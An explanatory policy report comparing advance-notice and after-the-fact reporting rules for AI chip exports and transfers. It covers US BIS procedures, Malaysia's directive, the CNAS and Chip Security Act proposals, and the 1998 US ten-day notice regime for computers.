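# Advance notice versus after-the-fact reporting of AI chip transfers

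## What counts as a chip transfer, and when can it be reported?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models in data centres. Some governments restrict who may have the most powerful ones, so they need a way to learn where those chips are. They usually require the seller or owner to submit a filing, which is called advance notice if it is due before a chip changes hands or moves, and an after-the-fact report if it is due afterwards. Officials may still be able to stop a shipment if they receive advance notice, but with an after-the-fact report they can only try to trace it.

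### The chips and the rules

The United States has the most developed rules, which identify chips mainly by two measures of performance. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. An exporter using the notice procedure in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* must supply both figures, with a data sheet showing whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The controls also cover servers containing these chips, which is how most of them are shipped.

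The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. It restricts AI chips because large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, as it explained most recently in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI because an executive order changed the official term.) BIS's main concern is China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces a steady if uneven tightening since October 2022, aimed at keeping Chinese companies from the computing power that the most advanced models need.

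Nobody outside the trade knows how well the restrictions work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. These figures are uncertain because they come from a model that extrapolates from known cases, but such a wide range is itself a reason to want better records.

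BIS regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover everything in the United States, US-made goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods made with American technology. Most of these items need no licence. Whether a particular shipment needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Even when a shipment would need a licence, an exception may apply. BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, goods that would otherwise need a licence. Sometimes one of the conditions is a filing. Since November 2026, for example, AI chips bound for Malaysia have needed a licence unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Two identical racks of servers going to the same city can therefore require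 either prior approval or a report, depending on the buyer.

### Owner, place and user

A transfer is a change in who owns a chip or where it is kept. These changes often happen together, but either can happen alone. If a data-centre operator in Malaysia sells its servers to a bank and leases them straight back, the chips have a new owner but stay in the same racks. Trucking the servers from Johor to Kuala Lumpur would change only their location.

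American export law divides the field differently. The definitions in BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that sets their scope, cover three events:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States, as when a factory in Texas sends servers to Malaysia. A stop in Singapore on the way makes no difference, since the law treats the shipment as an export to its final destination.
- A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian operator sends those servers on to Thailand.
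- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country, as when the operator hands the servers to another company down the road.

Neither the leaseback nor the truck journey fits any of these definitions. A change of ownership alone counts as an export or re-export only for spacecraft, and a move within one country counts as an in-country transfer only if the user or the use also changes. As the definitions are worded, a filing rule limited to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers would leave BIS unaware of both. This is presumably why CNAS proposed a notification requirement that names ownership transfers separately.

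A chip's use can also change while its owner and location stay the same, as when an operator rents out computing power over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity in this way fell outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence when a foreign data centre begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, even if no server has moved or been sold. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even to an operator who had no part in the original export.

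### One batch of servers

Suppose a company in Texas sells 200 servers to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, and the operator resells some of them two years later. The table shows when each kind of filing could occur. These are options open to a government, and no single country's law contains them all.

| Stage | What happens | Filings that could fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The operator sends a purchase order | Licence application; early advance notice |
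| Contract | Both sides sign, perhaps on condition that the government approves | Licence application; advance notice |
| Payment | The operator pays a deposit, then the balance | Advance notice, though cancelling now costs money |
| Dispatch | The servers leave the factory | Last moment for advance notice; any waiting period must be over |
| Border crossing | The servers leave the United States | Customs filing on or about the day |
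| Installation | The operator puts the servers in racks and switches them on | Report within days; confirmation of delivery |
| Operation | The servers run for two years | Monthly or yearly return; report of theft or loss |
| Resale | The operator sells 50 servers to another company | All of the above again, with the operator now the seller |

Real transactions don't always follow the sequence in the table. A notice can come even before the order. BIS's existing procedure for some chips lets exporters base the quantities in a notice on estimated future sales, provided that they have a purchase order before each shipment leaves. Ownership may pass at the factory gate, at the port or on delivery, depending on the contract. A rule that requires a report "within ten days of the transfer" therefore has to specify which event starts the ten-day period. If the period starts at dispatch, officials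 may receive the report on a sea shipment before the servers reach Malaysia. If it starts at installation, the servers could sit in a warehouse for months, or disappear from it, before a report is due.

A shipment can sometimes be stopped even after dispatch. Under BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), if BIS tells an exporter mid-journey that the goods need a licence, the exporter may not complete the transaction without one. This power exists only under certain end-user and end-use controls, which were originally aimed at weapons programmes. Officials must also know about the shipment while it is in transit, so a report that arrives a month later is too late. BIS was more lenient when it changed the general rules in November 2026, giving qualifying shipments already en route a conditional 30-day grace period.

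After delivery, the government's main tool is the post-shipment check, a visit or other test to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. Officials can get the address to visit from a recent transfer report. BIS has statutory authority to conduct these checks abroad, but its officials are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

Resale is the hardest stage to cover, because buyer and seller may both be foreign. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, published by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 US election, found American precedents for making US organisations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for enforcing such reports between two foreign organisations. It predicted that allies would object to such enforcement. The November 2026 rule has since extended reporting to some resales, including some by foreign sellers.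 Anyone who re-exports chips to a newly restricted country, or transfers them within one, must report if the sale relies on the exemption for American-owned buyers.

### From strictest to loosest

Seven timings are possible. The order below runs from the one that leaves the seller least freedom to the one that leaves most.

1. Prior approval. The transfer is illegal until the authority says yes, as with a licence. How hard it is to get a yes can vary a great deal. In January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with no change in when the exporter must apply. An authority can also attach terms to its yes. The same rule, as filed with the Federal Register, caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes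 to customers in the United States.
2. Advance notice with a waiting period. The seller files, then holds the goods for a fixed number of days. The 25-day and 30-day notices that turn up in AI chip rules and proposals are of this kind.
3. Advance notice without a waiting period. The seller must file first but may ship an hour later. Officials can intervene only if they read quickly and have some separate power to halt the goods.
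4. A filing on the day. Customs records work more or less like this, and exporters already submit them electronically.
5. A report within days of the transfer. The goods have gone, but probably not far, and the people involved still remember the deal.
6. A monthly or yearly return. One document covers many transfers. It suits totals and patterns better than individual cases, and unless the form asks for every step, a server sold twice between returns may show up only with its final owner.
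7. A report only when something has gone wrong, such as a theft or a suspicious customer. Officials hear nothing about ordinary sales, which leaves them without a normal pattern to compare the odd ones against.

Whether a filing comes before or after a transfer doesn't determine how much information it contains. A yearly return that lists every serial number may give officials more information than an advance notice that lists only a model and a quantity. The same transfer can also require both kinds of filing, since a licence may require its holder to report delivery.

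### What silence means

The default on silence is the legal rule for what happens if the authority has not answered by the end of a waiting period. It is separate from the length of the period.

Suppose sellers file 1,000 notices a month, each with a 30-day wait, and officials have time to read 400. If the seller may ship unless officials object, the other 600 shipments leave after 30 days without review. The notice then delays the sale, and the authority can object during the delay if it spots a problem and has the power to act. If it lacks that power, the seller waits 30 days and ships. If the seller must instead wait for approval, the notice is in effect a licence application, and the 600 unreviewed shipments stay in the warehouse even if they are harmless.

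A staff shortage at the authority therefore lets more shipments through unreviewed if silence counts as consent, and lengthens the queue for everybody if silence counts as refusal. This matters for BIS, which CNAS described in June 2025 as under-resourced, with a budget of $191 million and enforcement funding that had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew.

Some rules try to ensure that the exporter always gets an answer. BIS's existing notice procedure is legally a notification, but it works much like a quick licence. On the twenty-fifth day, the tracking system shows either a confirmation number or an instruction to apply for a licence. The exporter enters the number in the customs filing, as BIS's *License exceptions* page explains, so a shipment without one should be easy to spot at the border. The clock stops during a government shutdown, a catastrophe or a computer failure lasting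 several days, so an exporter cannot treat silence during these periods as consent.

### Three tests

Three tests help in comparing the timings, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another.

Officials have a chance to intervene if they can still stop a transfer or change its terms after reading the filing. They need enough time, the legal power to act, enough staff to read the filings, and enough detail in each filing to tell a bad sale from a good one.

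A rule deters diversion if it discourages people from passing chips to users or places that the authorities have not approved. Someone planning diversion can lie in an advance notice as easily as in a later report, or file neither. In the simplest model, a smuggler goes ahead when the expected profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting caught. A filing rule deters if it raises that probability, or if a false filing adds an offence that prosecutors find easier to prove than the smuggling.

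The last test is how many days the rule adds to legitimate sales, and how predictable that delay is. BIS calls the security of the United States its paramount concern. Under its guiding principles, in a version archived in 2013, BIS was also supposed to avoid harming the competitiveness of American industry "without any appreciable national security benefits". A waiting period delays every seller who files, so by that standard the security benefit of stopping or deterring some shipments has to justify delaying all the others.

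## What do AI chip rules and proposals require, and when?

The United States and Malaysia both require advance notice of some AI chip shipments, and officials in both countries can respond by requiring a licence or permit. Reporting after the transfer is less developed. BIS attached reporting conditions to some sales in its November 2026 rule, but the more detailed schemes are a think tank's draft regulation, a bill that Congress may soon pass, and a 2025 rule that BIS chose not to enforce.

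### Twenty-five days before a sale to China

Sending the most powerful data-centre chips to China requires a licence from BIS. In October 2023, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for a middle group of chips. This group includes less powerful data-centre chips and very powerful chips sold for other purposes, such as gaming. Eileen Albanese, a director at BIS, explained in *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088* (2023), a memo to the White House budget office, that the notice required under NAC was meant to let BIS and other agencies evaluate the national security risk of chips in this range.

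The procedure is in BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. It applies to exports and re-exports to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. It also applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, wherever the company itself is. A sale to the Singapore office of a Shenzhen company therefore needs a notice, even though the chips are going to Singapore. The steps are these:

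1. The seller obtains a written purchase order. Samples don't need one, though they may still need a notice.
2. The seller files through BIS's online licensing system, on the ordinary licence application form, with "NAC" in one of the boxes. A company re-exporting the chips from a third country does the same.
3. BIS registers the notice and has 25 calendar days from that date to decide whether the sale needs a licence.
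4. If it doesn't, the seller enters the confirmation number in the customs filing and ships.

The filing describes the buyer as well as the chip. BIS returns any notice that names more than one receiving company or more than one end user, and it does not let a distributor be a party. A notice can cover up to six items, though BIS recommends one model at a time. Officials therefore learn the intended user before the chips ship. This is useful if, as CNAS thinks, most smuggling happens further down the supply chain, after distributors have sold the chips on.

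In January 2025, BIS sought more information from sellers. *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the additions: every NAC and licence approval for the same user in the past 12 months, the chip's memory bandwidth, and whether the chips will go into a computing cluster. If they will, the seller must give the cluster's total computing power and say whether outside companies will use it. The 12-month history would help officials notice a buyer building up a large stock through small orders. But the additions were part of the diffusion rule, a package of worldwide chip controls, and BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce that rule's new requirements, so it is doubtful whether sellers have to supply the extra information.

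The 25 days include weekends and holidays. If BIS registers a notice on 1 March, its answer is due on 26 March. The seller must submit the notice at least 25 days before shipping, but BIS counts from registration, so a slow registration lengthens the wait. Days when the government is shut down don't count, so a three-week shutdown during the period would extend the wait to 46 days. The normal 25 days is two and a half times the ten days' notice that US computer exporters had to give from 1998.

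BIS warned in December 2023 guidance that approval after 25 days would not be routine, according to an account on JD Supra. It would consider the type of item, the quantity, the user and the use, and might require a licence even for a chip that met all the technical conditions. Because one buyer might therefore get a particular graphics card without a licence while another could not, BIS had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips.

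The regulation does not cover the case where the tracking system shows nothing on the twenty-fifth day. The seller would then have no confirmation number, so the goods would probably stay where they were.

One notice can cover repeat shipments of the same items to the same user, up to the total quantity and value the seller listed. If a notice covers 1,000 chips and the seller sends 100 a month, the first batch waits 25 days and the other nine leave with no further wait. This is much less burdensome than a separate notice for every shipment, but officials assess the buyer only once. Section 740.8 itself sets no expiry date for the confirmation.

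Transfers inside China and Macau need no notice. A company in Shenzhen could receive chips after a full 25-day review and sell them to a company in Beijing a week later without anyone having to notify BIS. The notice therefore gives BIS good information about the chips' first user in China but none about later ones. The seller would still need a purchase order, and American law separately forbids passing the chips to certain users, but those prohibitions are hard to enforce when nobody has to report the resale.

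### Thirty days before a shipment leaves Malaysia

Malaysia introduced its own notice requirement on 14 July 2025. The month before, CNAS had named Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan as examples of the countries where most violations of American export rules probably occur. The Malaysian directive covers exports, goods in transit and transhipment (moving cargo from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to its destination), including in the country's free-trade zones. It does not cover sales between two companies in Malaysia.

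The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) explains the procedure in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*. The exporter first checks the chip against a technical annex, which uses the same two measures as the American rules. The top tier begins at a total processing performance of 4,800. A chip reaches that figure with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800), or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

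If the chip meets the specification, or the exporter can't tell whether it does, the exporter fills in an assessment form and emails it to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The secretariat evaluates the form and emails back whether the exporter needs a permit. If so, the exporter then applies for one separately.

The form has sections for the chip, the end user and the end use, with boxes for whether the user is a military body or has been under sanctions. It also covers the ports of loading and discharge, the estimated dates of departure and arrival, the carrier, and a tracking number if there is one. Customs officers could use these details to find a particular consignment. Exporters must also declare whether they have permission from the chip's country of origin to re-export it, and attach the American licence where one applies.

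MITI sets no deadline for its answer and does not explain what an exporter may do if 30 days pass without one. It tells exporters to obtain "the necessary approvals/permit", so a careful exporter would keep waiting. The 30 days are best read as a minimum, plus the time a permit application takes. Companies with an internal compliance programme can apply for one permit to cover several shipments, though MITI decides case by case.

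Who has to file is less clear. On the day the directive took effect, MITI announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that "all exports" of such chips now needed a permit. But the legal basis it cites, section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, is much narrower. Section 12 is a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list, and it requires 30 days' notice only from someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods will go to a restricted activity.

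A restricted activity means support for weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people engaged in it. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law firm Rahmat Lim concluded from a plain reading that an exporter who neither knows of nor suspects a restricted activity does not have to give notice, but left open whether the ministry would insist on it anyway. On chip origin, however, the firm found the directive broader than the press statement, because it applies to advanced AI chips from anywhere and the statement covers only those of US origin.

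A Malaysian company that wants to send a rack of servers to a university in Thailand, and has no reason to suspect anything, needs a permit according to the press statement. According to the guideline, it should submit the form and wait for a reply. Under the Act, it can ship. Most companies would probably file, given the penalties. A company that breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to RM20 million if it acted knowingly and up to RM10 million if it didn't. Individuals face up to ten years in prison if they acted knowingly and up to five if they didn't.

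On the narrow reading, the notice would be of little use against smugglers. Honest exporters without suspicions would file nothing, so the duty to file would fall mostly on people with something to hide. Most of the chips that worry the US government are also going to commercial AI companies, and those buyers may have no link to weapons that an exporter would recognise. MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to put AI chips on the control list. Listing them would remove the need to show suspicion.

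### Up to two months after the transfer

The June 2025 CNAS study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist has the fullest design for after-the-fact reporting. They drafted a new section of the EAR, 743.7, modelled on an existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras. They believe BIS could adopt it with its present powers and budget. Nobody would need permission or have to wait before transferring chips. BIS would collect the reports in a database and use them to look for diversion.

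Under the draft, owners must report when more than 100 computers or other assemblies containing AI chips change location or ownership over any three-month period, if a foreign place or company is involved. Bare chips fall in a separate category. Because the threshold applies to assemblies rather than individual chips, an owner could transfer 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips in total, in three months without filing a report.

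Small sellers could also fall below the reporting threshold. Grunewald and Fist estimate from news reports that the average vendor of smuggled chips in China sells roughly 200 a year, or 50 a quarter, although some single orders ran into the thousands. They also describe shell companies that each buy a relatively small number of chips. A distributor supplying several of these companies might cross the threshold and have to report, but the shell companies would not.

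The draft covers transfers that American export law does not, such as trucking servers across Malaysia or selling them to a bank and leasing them back. A change of location is any move from one street address to another, even between two buildings of the same company. A change of ownership includes gifts, sales between affiliated companies and some mergers, even if the servers do not move. Loans and leases do not count, so in a leaseback the operator would report only the sale.

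The owner before the transfer is responsible for the report. (In the main text of the study the duty falls on whoever "initiates a transaction", which could be a buyer or a broker.) The owner sends BIS the purchase order, if there is one, and a spreadsheet with a line for every item:

- the serial number, or whichever identifier on the device is hardest to tamper with
- the product name and export classification
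- whether the owner has declared the item lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner, and of whoever owns or runs the new location
- the dates on which the transaction "is expected to" begin and to be completed

If officials later found a smuggled server in China, they could use its serial number to look up the last reported owner and start investigating there.

The report is due by the last day of the month after the month of the transfer. Transfers on 1 March and 31 March must therefore both be reported by 30 April, which allows 60 days for the first and 30 days for the second. In a non-leap year, the time allowed ranges from 28 days (31 January to 28 February) to 61 days (1 July to 31 August) and averages about a month and a half. An owner who wanted to delay disclosure as long as the rule permits would transfer chips at the start of a month.

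In the study's main text, Grunewald and Fist propose a shorter deadline than the draft regulation's. Owners would report "within a month", so a report on a 1 March transfer would be due around 1 April instead of 30 April. The difference could determine whether the chips can still be traced. Grunewald and Fist say lead times for smuggled chips in 2024 were a matter of weeks, so under the draft regulation, a server could be running in China before its last lawful owner had to report the transfer.

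A report's deadline can also pass before the owner's transfers exceed the reporting threshold. Suppose an owner transfers 60 servers on 10 January and another 60 on 20 March. The total passes 100 only in March, but a report on the January transfer would have been due by 28 February. The draft doesn't address this, but BIS could easily fix it, for instance by counting the deadline from the day the total passes 100.

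Requiring expected dates is also odd, because the transaction will normally be over by the time the report is due, and the owner will know when it began and ended. Expected dates belong in an advance notice. An owner could file early, which would give BIS a date to watch for, but the draft gives owners no reason to do so. If BIS adopted the text, it would do better to require actual dates, because a false date for a past event is easier to disprove than a wrong forecast.

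### A report when a chip goes missing

Congress has been working on a reporting duty triggered by signs of a problem rather than by a transfer. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. It would have required exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. Licence holders would also have had to "promptly report" any credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

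The bill does not define "promptly", and the lag between a diversion and the report would depend mainly on how long the licence holder took to find out. If a buyer in Malaysia sent servers to China on 1 March and the American exporter learned of it on 1 September, a report on 3 September would be prompt, even though the servers had been gone for six months. The duty would also apply only to people with a licence or other authorisation, so a foreign reseller who had never applied for one would not have to report a diversion, even if he knew about it.

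Later versions weakened the reporting requirement. The July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), kept the duty to report promptly but moved its start from 180 days after enactment to a year. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so the department could leave it out.

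The trigger for reporting is also different. Companies would report when a security check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. This could bring reports much sooner than requiring them only once a company has credible information of diversion. It could also cause more false alarms, since a data centre with a faulty network connection might fail the check even if no chips had been diverted.

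A failure can be reported only after a check, so the timing of reports depends on the kind of check used. One option is a "ping", in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals have a maximum speed, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Other options are periodic on-site audits and periodic statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips. A ping could run every day, while an audit might happen once a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, adds that periodic inspections need not be random. A data centre that knows the date of an audit has time to hide problems beforehand.

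The June 2026 text is stronger in one respect. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and could demand the information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips. The 2025 versions would let it demand this information only from holders of a licence or other authorisation. The wider power would allow but not require Commerce to build a register much like the one CNAS proposed, and to choose its own deadline for reports.

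### Both timings in one rule

BIS had already designed a rule that combined advance notice with later paperwork. The diffusion rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement for top-tier chips worldwide, with exceptions. One exception, called Low Processing Performance, let a buyer outside China and similar countries receive chips with a combined processing performance of up to 26.9 million each year without a licence. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, scores roughly 15,800, so the allowance was about 1,700 H100s a year.

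Before every sale, sellers needed a signed certificate from the buyer confirming, among other things, that it had not used up its yearly allowance. They had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days after the export. For any shipment with a combined performance of 3.2 million or more (about 200 H100s), they also had to email BIS beforehand, but there was no waiting period.

The combination makes sense because officials get early notice of the most important shipments and a paper record of the rest. But the threshold applied to each shipment separately, with no running total, so a buyer could take the whole year's 1,700 chips in nine shipments of about 190 without BIS ever receiving an advance notice. BIS would learn of each shipment from the certificate, up to a month later. CNAS's three-month total protects better against this kind of splitting, although it handles deadlines awkwardly.

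Another part of the diffusion rule required much longer notice. Trusted data-centre companies could apply for a single authorisation to build in most of the world, and then had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to any new site. This is the longest notice described here, but it may have been one of the easier ones to meet because data centres take a long time to build. A filing due at the planning stage can give officials a lot of time without delaying a finished product.

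Companies were to comply with the new requirements from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce them, so they were never tested. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported in June that BIS had clarified the limits of this policy. Companies with headquarters in China, Macau or similar countries still need licences for top-tier chips wherever they operate, because that requirement predates the diffusion rule.

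### The position in early December 2026

NAC stayed in the regulations after the diffusion rule ended. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions*, a copy of the regulations revised to late February 2026, still includes it as section 740.8. NAC does not cover the most powerful chips that the United States now permits for China, such as Nvidia's H200. These chips need a licence, and BIS has reviewed applications case by case since January 2026. The Commerce Department drafted a new worldwide licensing rule in March 2026 but withdrew it. The most recent change is the November 2026 rule, which requires licences and reports for a narrower set of countries.

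BIS has also exempted some buyers from case-by-case licensing. It has approved a list of named recipients in the United Arab Emirates, set out in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, who may receive certain advanced chips without a licence. Officials vet each recipient once, in advance. This resembles NAC's treatment of repeat shipments but goes a good deal further.

The Chip Security Act is close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a site that tracks legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) connected its new urgency to the indictment, a week earlier, of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By July it was in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill,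 along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, as a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), reported. (The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.)

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to join the final defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the package is likely to pass. Its final wording could still differ from the June text, including on whether a reporting duty is optional.

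Even then, reports would not start for some time. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the June timetable still applied, Commerce would have to send Congress a study by late July 2027, propose a rule by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Nvidia's own tracking may come sooner. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Officials could then check on chips after delivery without a statute, but only as long as Nvidia kept the requirement.

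The AI Overwatch Act would add a requirement for advance notice to Congress. It would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Faisal reports, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. A seller of H200s, for example, would first need approval from BIS and then have to wait to see whether Congress objected. Congress rarely acts within 30 days, so most licences would probably still go through, but a month later than before.

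The table sets out the rules and proposals in order of timing, from prior approval to reports with no fixed deadline.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Timing | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for H200-class chips (in force) | Any sale to China | Approval before the sale | The seller may not ship |
| AI Overwatch Act (pending) | A licence for certain other advanced chips to countries of concern | 30 days for Congress to object | The licence apparently stands |
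| Diffusion rule, new data centres (unenforced) | First chips for a new site of an authorised company | 180 days before | Unclear |
| Malaysia's directive (in force) | Export, transit or transhipment; on a narrow reading, only with knowledge or suspicion of a restricted activity | At least 30 days before | Not stated; a careful exporter waits |
| Notified Advanced Computing (in force) | First shipment of mid-tier chips to a user in, or with a parent in, China and similar countries | At least 25 calendar days before | BIS must answer on day 25; without a number the goods in practice stay put |
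| Diffusion rule, large shipments (unenforced) | Shipment of about 200 H100s or more | Any time before | The seller may ship |
| Diffusion rule, buyer's certificate (unenforced) | Every shipment under the low-volume exception | Within 30 days after | None; the chips have gone |
| CNAS draft (proposal) | More than 100 items in three months | 28 to 61 days after | None; the chips have gone |
| Chip Security Act, 2025 versions (superseded) | Credible information of diversion or tampering | "Promptly" after learning of it | None; the chips have gone |
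| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version (pending) | A failed security check | For Commerce to decide, if it requires reports at all | None; the chips may have gone |

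## What happened when US exporters had to give ten days' notice of computer sales?

The closest historical test of advance notice against after-the-fact reporting comes from the late 1990s. The US Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) at first let companies sell powerful computers to civilian buyers in sensitive countries and report the sales afterwards. From February 1998 it required notice ten days before each sale. By September 2000 officials had challenged about one sale in 20, and most of the challenged sales never received a licence. The government was also supposed to inspect every computer after delivery, but in the first year it carried out only one inspection in China.

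### Exporters judge their own customers

The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters could sell computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS there without a licence if the buyer was civilian. Sales to military buyers, or to anyone linked to weapons of mass destruction, still needed one. Exporters had to decide for themselves which kind of buyer they had.

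Exporters kept records of each sale and sent the Commerce Department quarterly reports on sales made without a licence. These reports covered almost 96% of exports of such computers, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Many of them were of little use. One company named a single reseller although it used several, and another gave the end use of some computers as "resale", so officials would have learned only that a computer had gone to a dealer, months after the sale.

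In 1997 it emerged that American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licences. One Russian laboratory had received 17 of them. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations over shipments to Russia and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Some exporters may not have known who their customers were. Industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some countries, particularly China.

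### Ten days to object

Congress considered going back to licences. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, had recommended requiring a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to a third-tier country. According to the project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, the House passed an amendment to that effect and the Senate rejected it, both by large margins. Congress compromised on advance notice, which President Clinton signed into law on 18 November 1997 as section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for 1998, after two threats to veto the bill.

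The Clinton administration had lobbied hard against the ten-day notice requirement. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned that it "could create a bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project, which was defending a law it had helped to bring about, replied that there would be only two notices a week. It inferred this from the testimony of William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, that companies were exporting about two of the affected computers a week.

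Commerce set out the procedure in the Federal Register (1998). Suppose it registered a complete notice on 1 March. It had to forward the notice by 2 March to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Those four agencies had until 11 March to object in writing, and Commerce could object too. An objection from any of the five turned the notice into a licence application. If nobody objected, the law authorised the sale, and the exporter could ship on 12 March after checking a telephone tracking system for confirmation.

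Officials could not pause the ten-day period to ask questions or make enquiries abroad, which they could do when reviewing a licence application. This made the delay very predictable for sellers, but an agency with doubts had to object or let the sale proceed. An exporter who knew that the buyer was military was supposed to apply for a licence directly instead of filing a notice, and clearance gave such an exporter no protection.

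The same rule required the seller to send Commerce a report within 30 days of export, giving the user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number, and the model or serial numbers of the computers. Commerce estimated that a notice took 52.5 minutes to prepare and a report 15 minutes.

### What the notices caught

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers the first 13 months, from 3 February 1998 to 19 March 1999. Exporters filed 938 notices. Officials allowed 828 sales, sent 101 to licensing and returned nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision.

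*Export Controls* (Westin 2001), Senate testimony by Susan Westin, a GAO director, gives later figures. By the end of September 2000, exporters had filed 3,764 complete notices and 93 incomplete ones. Subtracting the earlier count from this later one gives a rough picture of the later 18 months.

| | Feb 1998 to Mar 1999 | Mar 1999 to Sept 2000 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete notices | 929 | 2,835 | 3,764 |
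| Complete notices per week | 16 | 35 | 27 |
| Allowed without a licence | 828 | 2,732 | 3,560 |
| Sent to licensing | 101 (10.9%) | 103 (3.6%) | 204 (5.4%) |
| Licence approved, with conditions | 16 | 23 | 39 |
| Licence denied | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Application returned | 79 | 74 | 153 |
| Total not approved | 85 (9.1%) | 80 (2.8%) | 165 (4.4%) |

The volume of notices was more than 13 times the two a week that the Wisconsin Project had inferred, but it was still small relative to the agencies' workload. Gary Milhollin, the group's director, told Congress in October 1999 that Commerce was already handling about 40 applications per working day, compared with three or four notices. He said Commerce could cope even if the notices doubled to seven a day, which is almost exactly the average they later reached.

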